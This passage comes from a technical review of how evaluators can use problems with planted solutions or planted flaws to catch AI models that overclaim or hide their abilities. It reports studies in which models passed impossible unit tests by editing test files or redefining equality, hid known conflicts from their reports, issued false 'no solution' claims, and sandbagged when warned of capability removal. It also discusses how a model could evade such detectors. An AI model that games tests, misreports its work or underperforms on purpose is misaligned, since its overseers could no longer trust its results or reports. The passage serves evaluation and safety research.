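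That running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning slightly more than polynomial. It is still far from practical, since *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10⁵³ for *n* = 10,000. For two-sided graphs with sides of different sizes, a similar construction has a polynomial-time detector, but for ordinary graphs the polynomial-time version of the conjecture survived until July 2026. Songtao Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then refuted it with another code-based plant and the following test:

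1. Choose a few "anchor" vertices, in proportion to log *n*, and about √*n* other vertices.
2. For each of the others, list its edges to the anchors as ones and zeros.
3. Extend each list with the products of small groups of its entries.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended lists are linearly dependent. If they are, answer "planted".

On null graphs, the lists are almost always independent. On planted graphs, every entry and every product is a low-degree polynomial in a hidden label of the vertex, so the lists lie in a space too small for them all to be independent. Noise doesn't hide the plant from this test because the lists are so short before step 3. With 30 anchors and 1% noise, about 74% of the lists contain no replaced entry. If those lists are dependent, the full set is too, whatever the other lists contain. The test takes about as long as reading the graph.

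AI models helped find this detector for a plant that the low-degree heuristic had rated as hidden. According to Mao's statement on the use of AI, GPT 5.4 replied that an early approach couldn't work. Several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction and the rank argument, and GPT 6 then cut the running time from polynomial to linear in the size of the graph.

Neither counterexample gives an algorithm for planted clique or random *k*-SAT. Buhai and colleagues still count the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness, though they call for a more careful theory. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but leaves open how to define such structure. His suggestion is a reason to doubt the hardness of Ahmadi and colleagues' formulas, whose signs come from a linear code, more than that of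 planted clique.

The heuristic is also less reliable when the null distribution doesn't consist of independent coin tosses, and few realistic ones do. Buhai and colleagues construct two kinds of random matrix that polynomials of degree up to about *n*^(1/3) can't tell apart, but that are easy to tell apart by their largest eigenvalue, even with noise.

### Cryptographic plants

An evaluator might borrow problems that cryptographers have long used to hide secrets from people actively looking for them. The best-known is factoring a product of two secret primes. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying, and the evaluator can set the difficulty by choosing the length of the primes.

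A product of two large primes is a poor plant in other respects. A model can run a fast primality test and learn that the number has factors, so it can't plausibly claim that no solution exists. The product is also easy to distinguish from a random number. Only about 4% of whole numbers have no prime factor below a million, so trial division tells the two apart with an advantage of about 0.96. The evaluator would at least have to draw the null instances from numbers without small factors.

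Noisy linear equations hide a secret much better. In *learning with errors*, or LWE, the evaluator chooses a secret list of whole numbers and a modulus, then publishes equations that are each slightly wrong. With the secret (12, 45, 7) and modulus 97, 31*x* + 8*y* + 60*z* equals 1,152, which leaves a remainder of 85. Adding an error of 2 gives the published equation, 31*x* + 8*y* + 60*z* ≈ 87. In the null distribution, the right-hand sides are random. With ten equations and no error greater than 2, about one null system in eight million has a solution.

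Three unknowns are easy to find by trying all 912,673 combinations, but cryptographers use hundreds. At those sizes they assume that every efficient detector has only a negligible advantage, a standard that planted cliques can't meet. But as with planted cliques, finding the secret would show a model that someone had planted it.

Neither problem resembles ordinary work. A model asked to solve a thousand noisy equations modulo a prime may think it is being tested or that the user is trying to break somebody's encryption. If it suspects an attack, it may refuse, which isn't sandbagging. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, so such refusals will probably become more common.

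### The results of late 2026

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis was a claim about the worst case. Planted clique and quiet planting depend on the difficulty of typical instances, so refuting the hypothesis doesn't by itself break them.

An algorithm that solves every formula in subexponential time also solves the planted ones, so after the refutation an evaluator can no longer assume that their difficulty grows exponentially with the number of variables. But the conjectures about quiet planting could still hold, because they rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and a subexponential algorithm can take much more than polynomial time.

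OpenAI's algorithm does not make any formula that could be written down easier to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

The lattice results concern LWE. Anthropic gave them to cryptographers in November, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) then assessed them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. In structured versions of LWE, a few coefficients generate many equations, which saves space but gives an attacker patterns to exploit.

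This too is an asymptotic result. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest parameters in the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG calls this scale "galactic", though it expects the attack to improve. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly subexponential time on ordinary computers and build on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

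An LWE plant is therefore still usable, and an evaluator has good reason to choose the unstructured kind. With 512 unknowns, 1,024 equations and 12 bits per coefficient, an unstructured instance takes about 0.8 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a structured one. The larger size matters for a web browser that makes thousands of connections, but not for a test file.

The December 5 statement is more worrying for an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards. They don't name the affected systems and aren't publishing their methods.

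Outsiders have had to infer what is affected from an advisory the US National Security Agency issued on December 2. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to set up encrypted connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA, the encryption system based on products of two primes, "might" be fine for now. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who received a briefing, as advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the *Financial Times* for the opposite view on RSA.

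Nobody outside a small group knows whether planted problems built from two primes are still hard enough at the usual sizes. The lattice attack changes how the required computation grows with problem size, but a test uses problems of a fixed size, and a weakness in deployed cryptography could matter at that size. An evaluator at another organisation might give an unreleased model a problem that the model can solve, with no way to find this out.

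### Choosing plants that can fail safely

The most obvious precaution is to use several unrelated kinds of planted problem, such as a noisy clique, a balanced random formula and an unstructured LWE system. Similarly, in cryptography, CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls agility, "not faith in any single algorithm", the real measure of readiness. An evaluator should also present the different kinds of problem in separate sessions, because a model that breaks one could infer that the others are tests too.

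The chances that a model can break different kinds of plant aren't fully independent. If they were, a model with a 10% chance of being able to break each of three kinds would have a one in a thousand chance of being able to break all three. The chances are linked because any hard plant yields a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The planting program turns random bits into an instance, and anyone who could work back from an instance to bits that produce it would also obtain a witness. Hirahara and Shimizu note this connection for planted clique. So if one-way functions don't exist, every kind of plant fails.

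Moderately hard problems might not stay hard either. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (Alman, Huang and Yeo, 2025) proves that without one-way functions, many problems that researchers believe take a fixed polynomial amount of time become easier on average. According to *Breaking Fine-Grained Cryptography (and How We Might Fix It)* (Nogler, Sheffield and Xi, 2026), one of them is *k*-SUM, the problem of finding *k* numbers in a list that add up to zero.

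Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI cryptanalysis should increase confidence in the problems that survive it, unless it undermines all of them. Most cryptographers don't expect it to undermine them all.

Evaluators should also estimate difficulty at the sizes they use, which they can do by running the best available solvers on a series of smaller instances and extrapolating. Suppose a solver takes one minute on formulas with 300 variables, and the time doubles with every 20 additional variables. A formula with 600 variables should then take about 23 days. If a model solves several such formulas in an hour each on similar hardware, it has beaten the estimate by a factor of about 550.

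If a model solves a planted instance that was assumed to be too hard for it, the evaluator should first check whether the file leaked the witness or the planting program used a weak random seed. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion instances, and a model that guessed the program could regenerate the beginning of each one and compare it with the instance it was given. If the model succeeds again on new instances with properly random seeds, the result reflects its ability. If null instances have no solutions, the model can also detect the plant by finding a solution, so the evaluator has to stop using that kind of plant with this model and recheck any earlier results that assumed it was hidden.

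A model's failure to find a plant is much weaker evidence that the plant is hidden, since a model that sandbags could also hide a new algorithm. The evidence has to come from other sources, including companies that have their strongest models attack these problems. CIRG urges these companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each. No such record exists for planted clique or quiet planting.

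## Catching models that overclaim

A test for overclaiming depends less on hardness assumptions than a test for hidden ability, because a false claim is false even if the model could have found the planted solution. The assumptions matter when the evaluator wants to use planted instances to infer how the model behaves on ordinary ones.

### Three claims and how to test them

A model might claim that it solved a problem, that the problem has no solution, or that it could solve problems of that kind.

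A planted solution disproves a model's claim that no solution exists. It helps check a model's claim to have solved the problem only when answers are hard to verify, as with spin glasses. An evaluator can also test claims of success with a problem that provably has no solution. Any such claim is then false, however convincing the work looks. Most published experiments take this approach, planting a flaw instead of a solution.

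A model that says "I could solve problems of this kind" is making a forecast about a whole class of problems. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a single instance can't reliably show that a problem is hard, because a program can have the details of that instance built in. The evaluator therefore needs a series of fresh instances, and planting guarantees that each one has a solution. Suppose a model says it can solve 60% of the solvable formulas of a certain size, and then solves 6 out of 20. If all 20 were planted and the forecast were accurate, the model would solve six or fewer in only about one in 150 such series. If the 20 were random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, about half would have no solution, so a model with an accurate forecast would be expected to solve about six. The evaluator can't tell from a shortfall on planted formulas whether the model overestimated itself or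 held back.

### Counting false certificates

Call a flat statement that no solution exists a *certificate*, whether or not any proof comes with it. Suppose a model issues certificates on a share *c* of null instances and a share *c*′ of planted ones. As shown earlier, the two shares can differ by at most ε if the plant is hidden from the model to within ε, so

*c*′ ≥ *c* − ε.

With *c* = 0.9, ε = 0.02 and 200 planted instances, the evaluator should expect at least 0.88 × 200 = 176 false certificates. The count would typically vary by chance by about 5 in either direction.

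A model can avoid this result by issuing few certificates. If it never claims more than "I found nothing", *c* is 0 and the inequality requires no false certificates. But a model that certifies 90% of null instances can't selectively withhold certificates from planted ones unless it can tell the two apart. Suppose the evaluator also runs 200 null instances, and the model certifies 180 of those but only 120 of the planted ones. The gap is 0.30, far more than ε and sampling error could explain, so the model must have found some of the solutions or noticed some other trace of the planting. The evaluator can then no longer use the 120 false certificates to estimate how often the model makes groundless claims on ordinary instances.

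When the plant stays hidden, the main benefit of the test is that it estimates how often the model would certify null instances. If the model certifies 88% of planted instances, it would certify between 86% and 90% of null ones, apart from sampling error, and almost none of those null certificates could come from a sound method.

An ε of 0.02 is plausible for some instances. In a graph with 10,000 vertices and a planted clique of 25, counting edges gives an advantage of about 0.017. A model with a computing cluster could find that clique by guessing, as the earlier estimate showed, so the figure holds only for a model with less computing power. The evaluator should also put each instance in a separate conversation, since small advantages add up when a model sees many instances together.

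Quietly planted formulas are more convenient. At the density suggested earlier for 5-SAT (25 clauses per variable), a null formula with 500 variables has fewer than 10⁻²¹ solutions on average, so the evaluator can treat every certificate on a null formula as true and every certificate on a planted one as false.

### Why the question must ask for certainty

The same calculation gives a model good reason to say "probably none". Suppose the model knows that one formula in a hundred is planted but can't tell which. It should then give every formula, including the planted ones, a 1% chance of having a solution. That forecast is calibrated, not an overclaim. But if the evaluator accepts only "yes" or "no", the model's best answer is always "no", which is reasonable even though it will be wrong on every planted formula.

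The evaluator should therefore let the model choose between three answers: a satisfying assignment, a statement that it has established that none exists, or "unresolved" with a probability. Only the second counts as a certificate. SAT solvers already make this distinction. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers specialised to narrow families of formulas, including random formulas with planted solutions. One of its methods supports an "unsatisfiable" verdict by rerunning the search and writing a proof for another program to check. If that fails, the solver can return "unknown".

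The prompt also has to be accurate about where the formulas come from. If it describes them as random, a model can correctly infer that a solution is extremely unlikely, and the false premise is the evaluator's fault. Even without being told this, a model might reasonably assume that a random-looking formula is random. It would be fairer to tell the model that some of the formulas may have a solution built in. This doesn't weaken the inequality, which requires only that the model can't tell which ones they are. But the warning may make the model more cautious than usual, and the test would then underestimate how often it overclaims in ordinary use.

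The probabilities can also reveal overclaiming. If the evaluator tells the model that half the formulas are planted, a model that can't detect the plant should answer close to 50% every time. If it repeatedly answers 5% instead, it is overconfident, even if it never issues a certificate.

### Problems with a planted flaw

Nobody appears to have measured *c* and *c*′ for an AI model. Yang and Wang's flawed-twin study reverses the design by counting how often a model reports solving an impossible mechanics problem.

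One of its problems concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. Under the stated loads, the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The valid version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, but the flawed version gives a reading of 2.84 mm downward. Two independent numerical methods confirmed that the flawed version is impossible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered "cannot solve" and explained the contradiction. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also pointed out the contradiction, but then ignored the gauge, calculated the lift-off and marked the problem "solved". An older model, Sonnet 5, took the reading as confirmation that the end of the beam stayed down.

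Fable 5.1's reply was typical of the newer models that missed flaws. The 12 misses in 90 replies mentioned earlier came from Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 of them answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved". A program that read only the status would miss the correction, though an engineer who read the whole reply would see it. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part of the answer.

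These misses are therefore mild overclaims, and the rate may not generalise. Eight of the 12 came from the beam problems, where ignoring a faulty gauge is a natural way to repair the problem. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. AI raters decided which replies stated the flaw, and no humans validated those decisions. Separate numerical checks did support the raters' judgment about which problem each model had answered.

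The valid twins are needed because a model that always answered "cannot solve" would reject all 30 flawed problems, whether or not it noticed the flaws. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 valid problems and only 10 flawed ones, each time citing the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models rarely rejected a valid problem, and 275 of their 279 rejections of flawed ones named the planted flaw. Models that solved more problems didn't always reject more flawed ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate problems but rejected only 7 flawed twins, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28.

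In a second round, Yang and Wang changed the reporting form for four Anthropic models. They replaced the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The prompt gave no instruction to look for flaws.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, "cannot solve" form | Flawed problems rejected, "flawed" form | Valid problems solved, first form → second | False alarms, first form → second |
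|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 | 0 → 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 | 0 → 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 | 1 → 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 2 |

The form had a large effect, probably because "cannot solve" sounds like an admission of inability and "flawed" suggests that the problem itself is worth checking. But it also led three of the four models to solve fewer valid problems. An evaluator who lets a model certify that no solution exists should expect the wording to matter just as much.

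The results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 12 flawed problems with the original form in this round, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model it was serving or the model's results vary that much without any change.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Programming tasks can also be made impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. In a "one-off" task, one test requires a wrong value, such as 5 when the specification implies that *f*(2) is 4. In a "conflicting" task, the tests require *f*(2) to be both 4 and 5. The model is instructed to follow the specification and report faulty tests. A program can pass only by violating the specification, so the benchmark counts every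 pass as cheating.

On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short algorithmic problems, it passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. Some programs detected the faulty test and returned the value it required. Others edited the test file, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

As in the mechanics study, the rates depended heavily on what the model could report. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On the conflicting algorithmic problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the strictest instructions replaced the loosest.

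Planted flaws need careful checking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark to study models trained in environments that reward misbehaviour, had to drop 54 of the 348 one-off software tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones. The benchmark's changes had broken those test files, and some didn't compile. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the original, correct solution failed each changed test, but that check can't detect a test that doesn't compile, because every solution fails it. A model that repairs such a file may be fixing a real error rather than cheating.

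More recent results differ widely between studies. Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of impossible algorithmic tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated in 120 episodes each, and they reported the contradiction in 238 of the 240. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of them.

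Ambiguous instructions partly explain the high rates. Ozer and Nti told the models to implement the specification, but also said the task would be accepted once all the tests passed, which a model could read as permission to satisfy the faulty test. When they added guidance that the specification takes priority and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further episodes. Passing the faulty test is also not in itself a false statement, so a model overclaims only when it reports the work as finished without saying how it passed.

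### False claims that no solution exists

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) comes closest to measuring false certificates. It tests four models on matching two groups of people according to ranked preferences. A matching is "super stable" if no two people from opposite groups who aren't matched with each other would both be at least as happy together as with their current partners. Such a matching may not exist when people are indifferent between partners. For example, if each group has two people and nobody has any preference, every matching fails because anyone could swap partners without loss.

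Fast algorithms can decide whether an instance has a solution, so Hosseini and colleagues could label each one correctly and include equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable instances. They used a similar design for markets in which people trade houses. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all well behind today's best models.

When the models had no option to say that no solution exists, they often missed infeasible instances and returned invalid answers. When the instructions offered that option, they recognised more of the infeasible instances but also declared many feasible ones infeasible, and the evaluators could prove those claims false. When the models only had to choose from a list of proposed matchings that included a valid one, none chose "none of the above". So the false claims seem to come from failing to find a solution and treating that failure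 as proof that none exists.

Feedback did little to correct this in the matching problems. Hosseini and colleagues could point out what was wrong with an invalid matching, but when a model answered "no solution", they had no matching to criticise. A planted witness would fix this, since the evaluator could show the model the known solution.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of overclaiming. First, the null answer was meant for instances with no solution, but a model that had given up might have used it too. A separate "unresolved" answer would have avoided this. Second, because fast algorithms can tell the two kinds of instance apart, the inequality *c*′ ≥ *c* − ε gives no guarantee. A better model could get all of these instances right, which it could not do if the planted solutions were well hidden.

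### Overclaims in ordinary work

None of these tests measures how often models overclaim in ordinary use. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 178 opening requests from users of a commercial science agent and ran each one with nine models. The requests had no reference answers, so three AI judges read the replies, inspected the files from each run and tagged any failures. Overclaiming, which the rubric defines as overstating the "quality, completeness, or certainty of what was done", was the most common of the 16 tags, appearing in 31.4% of assessments.

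The judges often disagreed about which runs deserved the overclaiming tag. At least one judge tagged 54.4% of the runs, at least two tagged 26.9%, and all three tagged only 12.9%. If they had applied the tag independently at the average rate, all three would have tagged about 3% of runs, so they agreed more often than chance would predict. Even so, the estimated rate of overclaiming is about four times higher if one judge's tag is enough than if all three must agree.

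The rates for individual models ranged from 6.4% of assessments for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Overall quality didn't fully explain these differences, since GPT-5.6 Luna received the tag in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, though their average scores were close. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and it scored its own work more favourably than the other judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. No human scored the runs, so nobody knows which judge's standards are closest to an expert's.

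Planted problems could help calibrate the judges in this kind of study, but they can't replace it, because most overclaims in scientific work concern things like data quality or the strength of a conclusion. An evaluator could mix in reports that contain known false certificates and count how many each judge catches. Zhong and colleagues did something similar with transcripts of models that had passed impossible tests. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on algorithmic problems, but only 42–65% on the more complex software tasks.

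### From a false claim to a dishonest one

A false statement may be an honest mistake. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Simpler behaviour can look similar. In their examples, a stick insect's body deceives predators without the insect deciding anything, a dog whines at the door because it has learned that this gets it into the garden, and a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model that issues false certificates might be more like the dog than the poker player, if confident answers earned it higher scores in training.

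The case for calling a false certificate a lie is especially weak when the plant is well hidden. If the model can't tell planted instances from null ones, it can't know that this formula has a solution, so its certificate is unjustified but not a lie. A lie would have to concern the model's own work, such as a claim that a solver proved the formula unsatisfiable when, according to the log, the solver ran out of time. The evaluator should therefore record every program the model runs and compare that record with the final report.

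Planted flaws are better evidence of what a model knew, because a capable model can notice them. Ozer and Nti had two AI judges read the reasoning and final reports from all 467 episodes in which a model cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the judges could read only summaries of the reasoning. The last column counts episodes in which the model recognised the conflict in its reasoning but either omitted it from the report or misrepresented the code there.

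| Model | Episodes with cheating, of 120 | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Knew and did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 0 |

The model identified the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of these episodes, so ignorance explains very little of the cheating. But it identified the conflict and failed to disclose it in only 34%. Kimi K3 broke the specification as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but never concealed it, a difference that a benchmark counting only passes would have missed.

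Even the 34% doesn't establish that the models intended to deceive. *why do models task game*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post that mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, reports that when models misrepresent their work, their reasoning often contains no plan to do so. A typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done." The post also finds that models that cheat more on agentic tasks tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. A general habit of producing plausible answers could explain both the cheating and the invented answers, but so could the developers' priorities. Smith and colleagues consider written reasoning a sound source of labels for current models, but warn that it would miss any deception a model doesn't put into words.

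Asking the model afterwards gives mixed results. In Ghosh's study, models disclosed the special case in all 55 runs where they cheated when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never mentioned it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute suggests that some of them may have misunderstood what was allowed.

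Smith and colleagues recommend testing whether a model's behaviour changes with its circumstances. An evaluator could give a model the same formulas but vary who will read the answer, or what happens if a formula is left unresolved. If the number of certificates changes while the evidence stays the same, lack of skill can't fully explain the behaviour. Ozer and Nti tried something like this by telling models that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 then cheated in 26 of 60 episodes instead of 57, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 75% instead of 97%. The other three models that cheated hardly changed. These comparisons were exploratory, and a model might also have learned to behave better whenever a prompt mentions an auditor, without reasoning about what the auditor would believe.

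The prompt must not supply the falsehood. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen. Gemini kept claiming this so firmly that the researchers think the prompt may have changed what it believed, in which case "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie. Similarly, a prompt that describes a formula as "known to be unsatisfiable" could lead a model to believe the false certificate it gives. A prompt that casts the model as an infallible solver invites role-play.

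Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict a stated belief as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. In a planted-solution test, the clearest example would be a log in which the model's own program prints a valid assignment, the model checks it, and the model then states in its final answer that none exists. This can happen only if the model can solve the problem, so the evaluator would need much easier planted problems than those that suit the false-certificate test.

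## Catching models that hide their abilities

When a model fails to find a planted solution, the evaluator learns little from the failure alone. The failure is evidence of sandbagging only if an honest model of the same ability would probably have succeeded, and the evaluator usually doesn't know how capable the model is.

Planted problems can give better evidence that a model is hiding its abilities than failure alone. The model might fail easy problems while solving harder ones, or do worse than a weaker model or an ordinary solver. It might pick the wrong answer more often than random guessing would. It might also behave differently on planted and null instances while claiming to see no difference between them.

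### How much a failure proves

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging. On a certain kind of planted formula, an honest model of the same ability fails 20% of the time, and a sandbagging model fails 90% of the time. After one failure, the probability of sandbagging is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 19%.

Each further failure, if independent of the others, multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 19. Five failures multiply them by 4.5⁵ ≈ 1,845, which brings them to about 97 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

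Planting contributes to this result by guaranteeing that every formula has a solution. If half the formulas had no solution and the evaluator couldn't tell which, an honest model would fail to find one 60% of the time and a sandbagging model 95% of the time. Five failures would then raise the probability of sandbagging to only 34%.

The 99% figure assumes that an honest model's failures are independent. But a single problem may make an honest model fail every formula, such as a solver that didn't install properly or a misreading of the file format. In the table, the average honest failure rate is still 20%, but some honest models are assumed to fail every formula for a reason like this, while the others fail independently.

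| Honest models that fail every item | Probability of sandbagging after one failure | After five failures | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 19% | 75% | 65% |
| 5% | 19% | 38% | 27% |
| 20% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

A one-in-a-hundred chance that the failures share a cause is enough to lower 99% to 75%. Beyond that point, more failures lower the figure further, because a sandbagging model that fails 90% of the time would probably have solved at least one of the first ten items, whereas a model with a broken solver would have solved none.

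Agents also give up too early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) studied two agents on long computer-security tasks. Without prompting, the agents ended more than 90% of their runs with budget left. When the software prompted them to continue, the average number of verified milestones, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for one agent and from 3.0 to 5.4 for the other. The agents often wrote in their notes that a goal was impossible, and they tended to stop sooner after restarting from such notes. In the cases that Kang and colleagues could compare, the agents later reached 11–14% of the goals they had judged impossible. An evaluator who saw only the first stop would have underestimated both agents. One who saw the later successes might have suspected them of holding back, although stalled exploration is a more ordinary explanation.

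An evaluator can rule out some shared causes by mixing in very easy items in the same format, starting a fresh conversation after each failure, and telling the model to continue when it stops. None of this helps if the evaluator has overestimated the model, since a weak honest model can fail as often as a strong sandbagging one.

Most experiments on sandbagging avoid this difficulty by inducing the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, describes two early ones. In the first, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In the second, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it had without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Researchers could recognise the sandbagging in both cases because they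 had also run the model without the instruction or warning.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a newer version of the same set-up. It tells a model that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that models with more than ten correct answers have capabilities removed. The paper claims only to show a propensity to sandbag. It explains that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour because it must be measured against the model's ability, which may be unknown.

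### Failing easy problems while solving hard ones

An evaluator who doesn't know a model's ability can still check whether its results are consistent with any single level of ability. Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty with 20 planted problems at each. An honest model might solve 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1 of them, for a total of 50. A model that aims for 50% by failing every other problem would also solve about 50, but with about 10 at each level. An honest model with a 95% success rate on the easiest problems would solve 10 or fewer of those 20 only about once in 90 million tests, again assuming independent failures.

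Psychologists formalise this with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of test questions and the ability of the people who take them. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply success depends on ability. A *person-fit* statistic then measures how improbable a particular pattern of right and wrong answers is for someone of the estimated ability.

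Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this on language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated the parameters from the answers of up to 192 models, then told some models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, person-fit caught 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category, and 97% of those in which it did so only when a trigger phrase appeared. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour on every item, because such a model looks much like an ordinary one with a different ability.

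Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those uniform cases. But an evaluator testing a new model may have no earlier results, or none from a time when the model was known to be trying. Even when a method has a high detection rate, a model it flags may still be more likely to be honest than sandbagging. For example, suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging. If a method that catches 90% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones flags this model, the probability rises to only 32%.

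The experiment used a benchmark of harmful requests, so "sandbagging" meant looking safer rather than less able. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point out that a model trained to evade the method could vary its answers more cleverly. The statistics should also apply to planted problems, though nobody appears to have tried this.

Planted problems suit this method because the evaluator can set their difficulty and generate as many fresh ones as needed. In a graph with 10,000 vertices, a planted clique of 200 is much easier to find with known fast methods than one of 50. If a model repeatedly found cliques of 50 but reported failure on cliques of 200, the difference would need an explanation. But a model that finds either clique can tell it was planted, so random formulas that usually have solutions anyway are safer.

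### What difficulty curves look like

Benchmarks built from generated problems give some idea of how honest results vary with difficulty. In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with 25 NP-complete problems, including clique and 3-SAT, and a generator that guarantees at least one solution to every instance. They ran ten models on 12 of the problems at ten levels of difficulty, with 90 instances per level. On 3-SAT, most of the models they accessed online solved at least 80% of the easiest instances and almost none of the hardest. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell more slowly but was still 15% or less at the hardest level.

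The decline occurs partly because Yang and colleagues used models' results to calibrate the levels. One exception to the pattern was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved more than half of the hardest instances of the shortest common superstring problem, while every other model solved less than 20%. Those instances have very long prompts, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled better than the other models. A curve measured on one honest model may therefore be a poor predictor of another honest model's results.

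The reasoning models wrote more as the problems got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes skipped the checking and offered what it called an educated guess, or tried to adapt the example solution from the prompt. Nobody had told these models to underperform, so a short, low-effort attempt at a hard problem is weak evidence of sandbagging.

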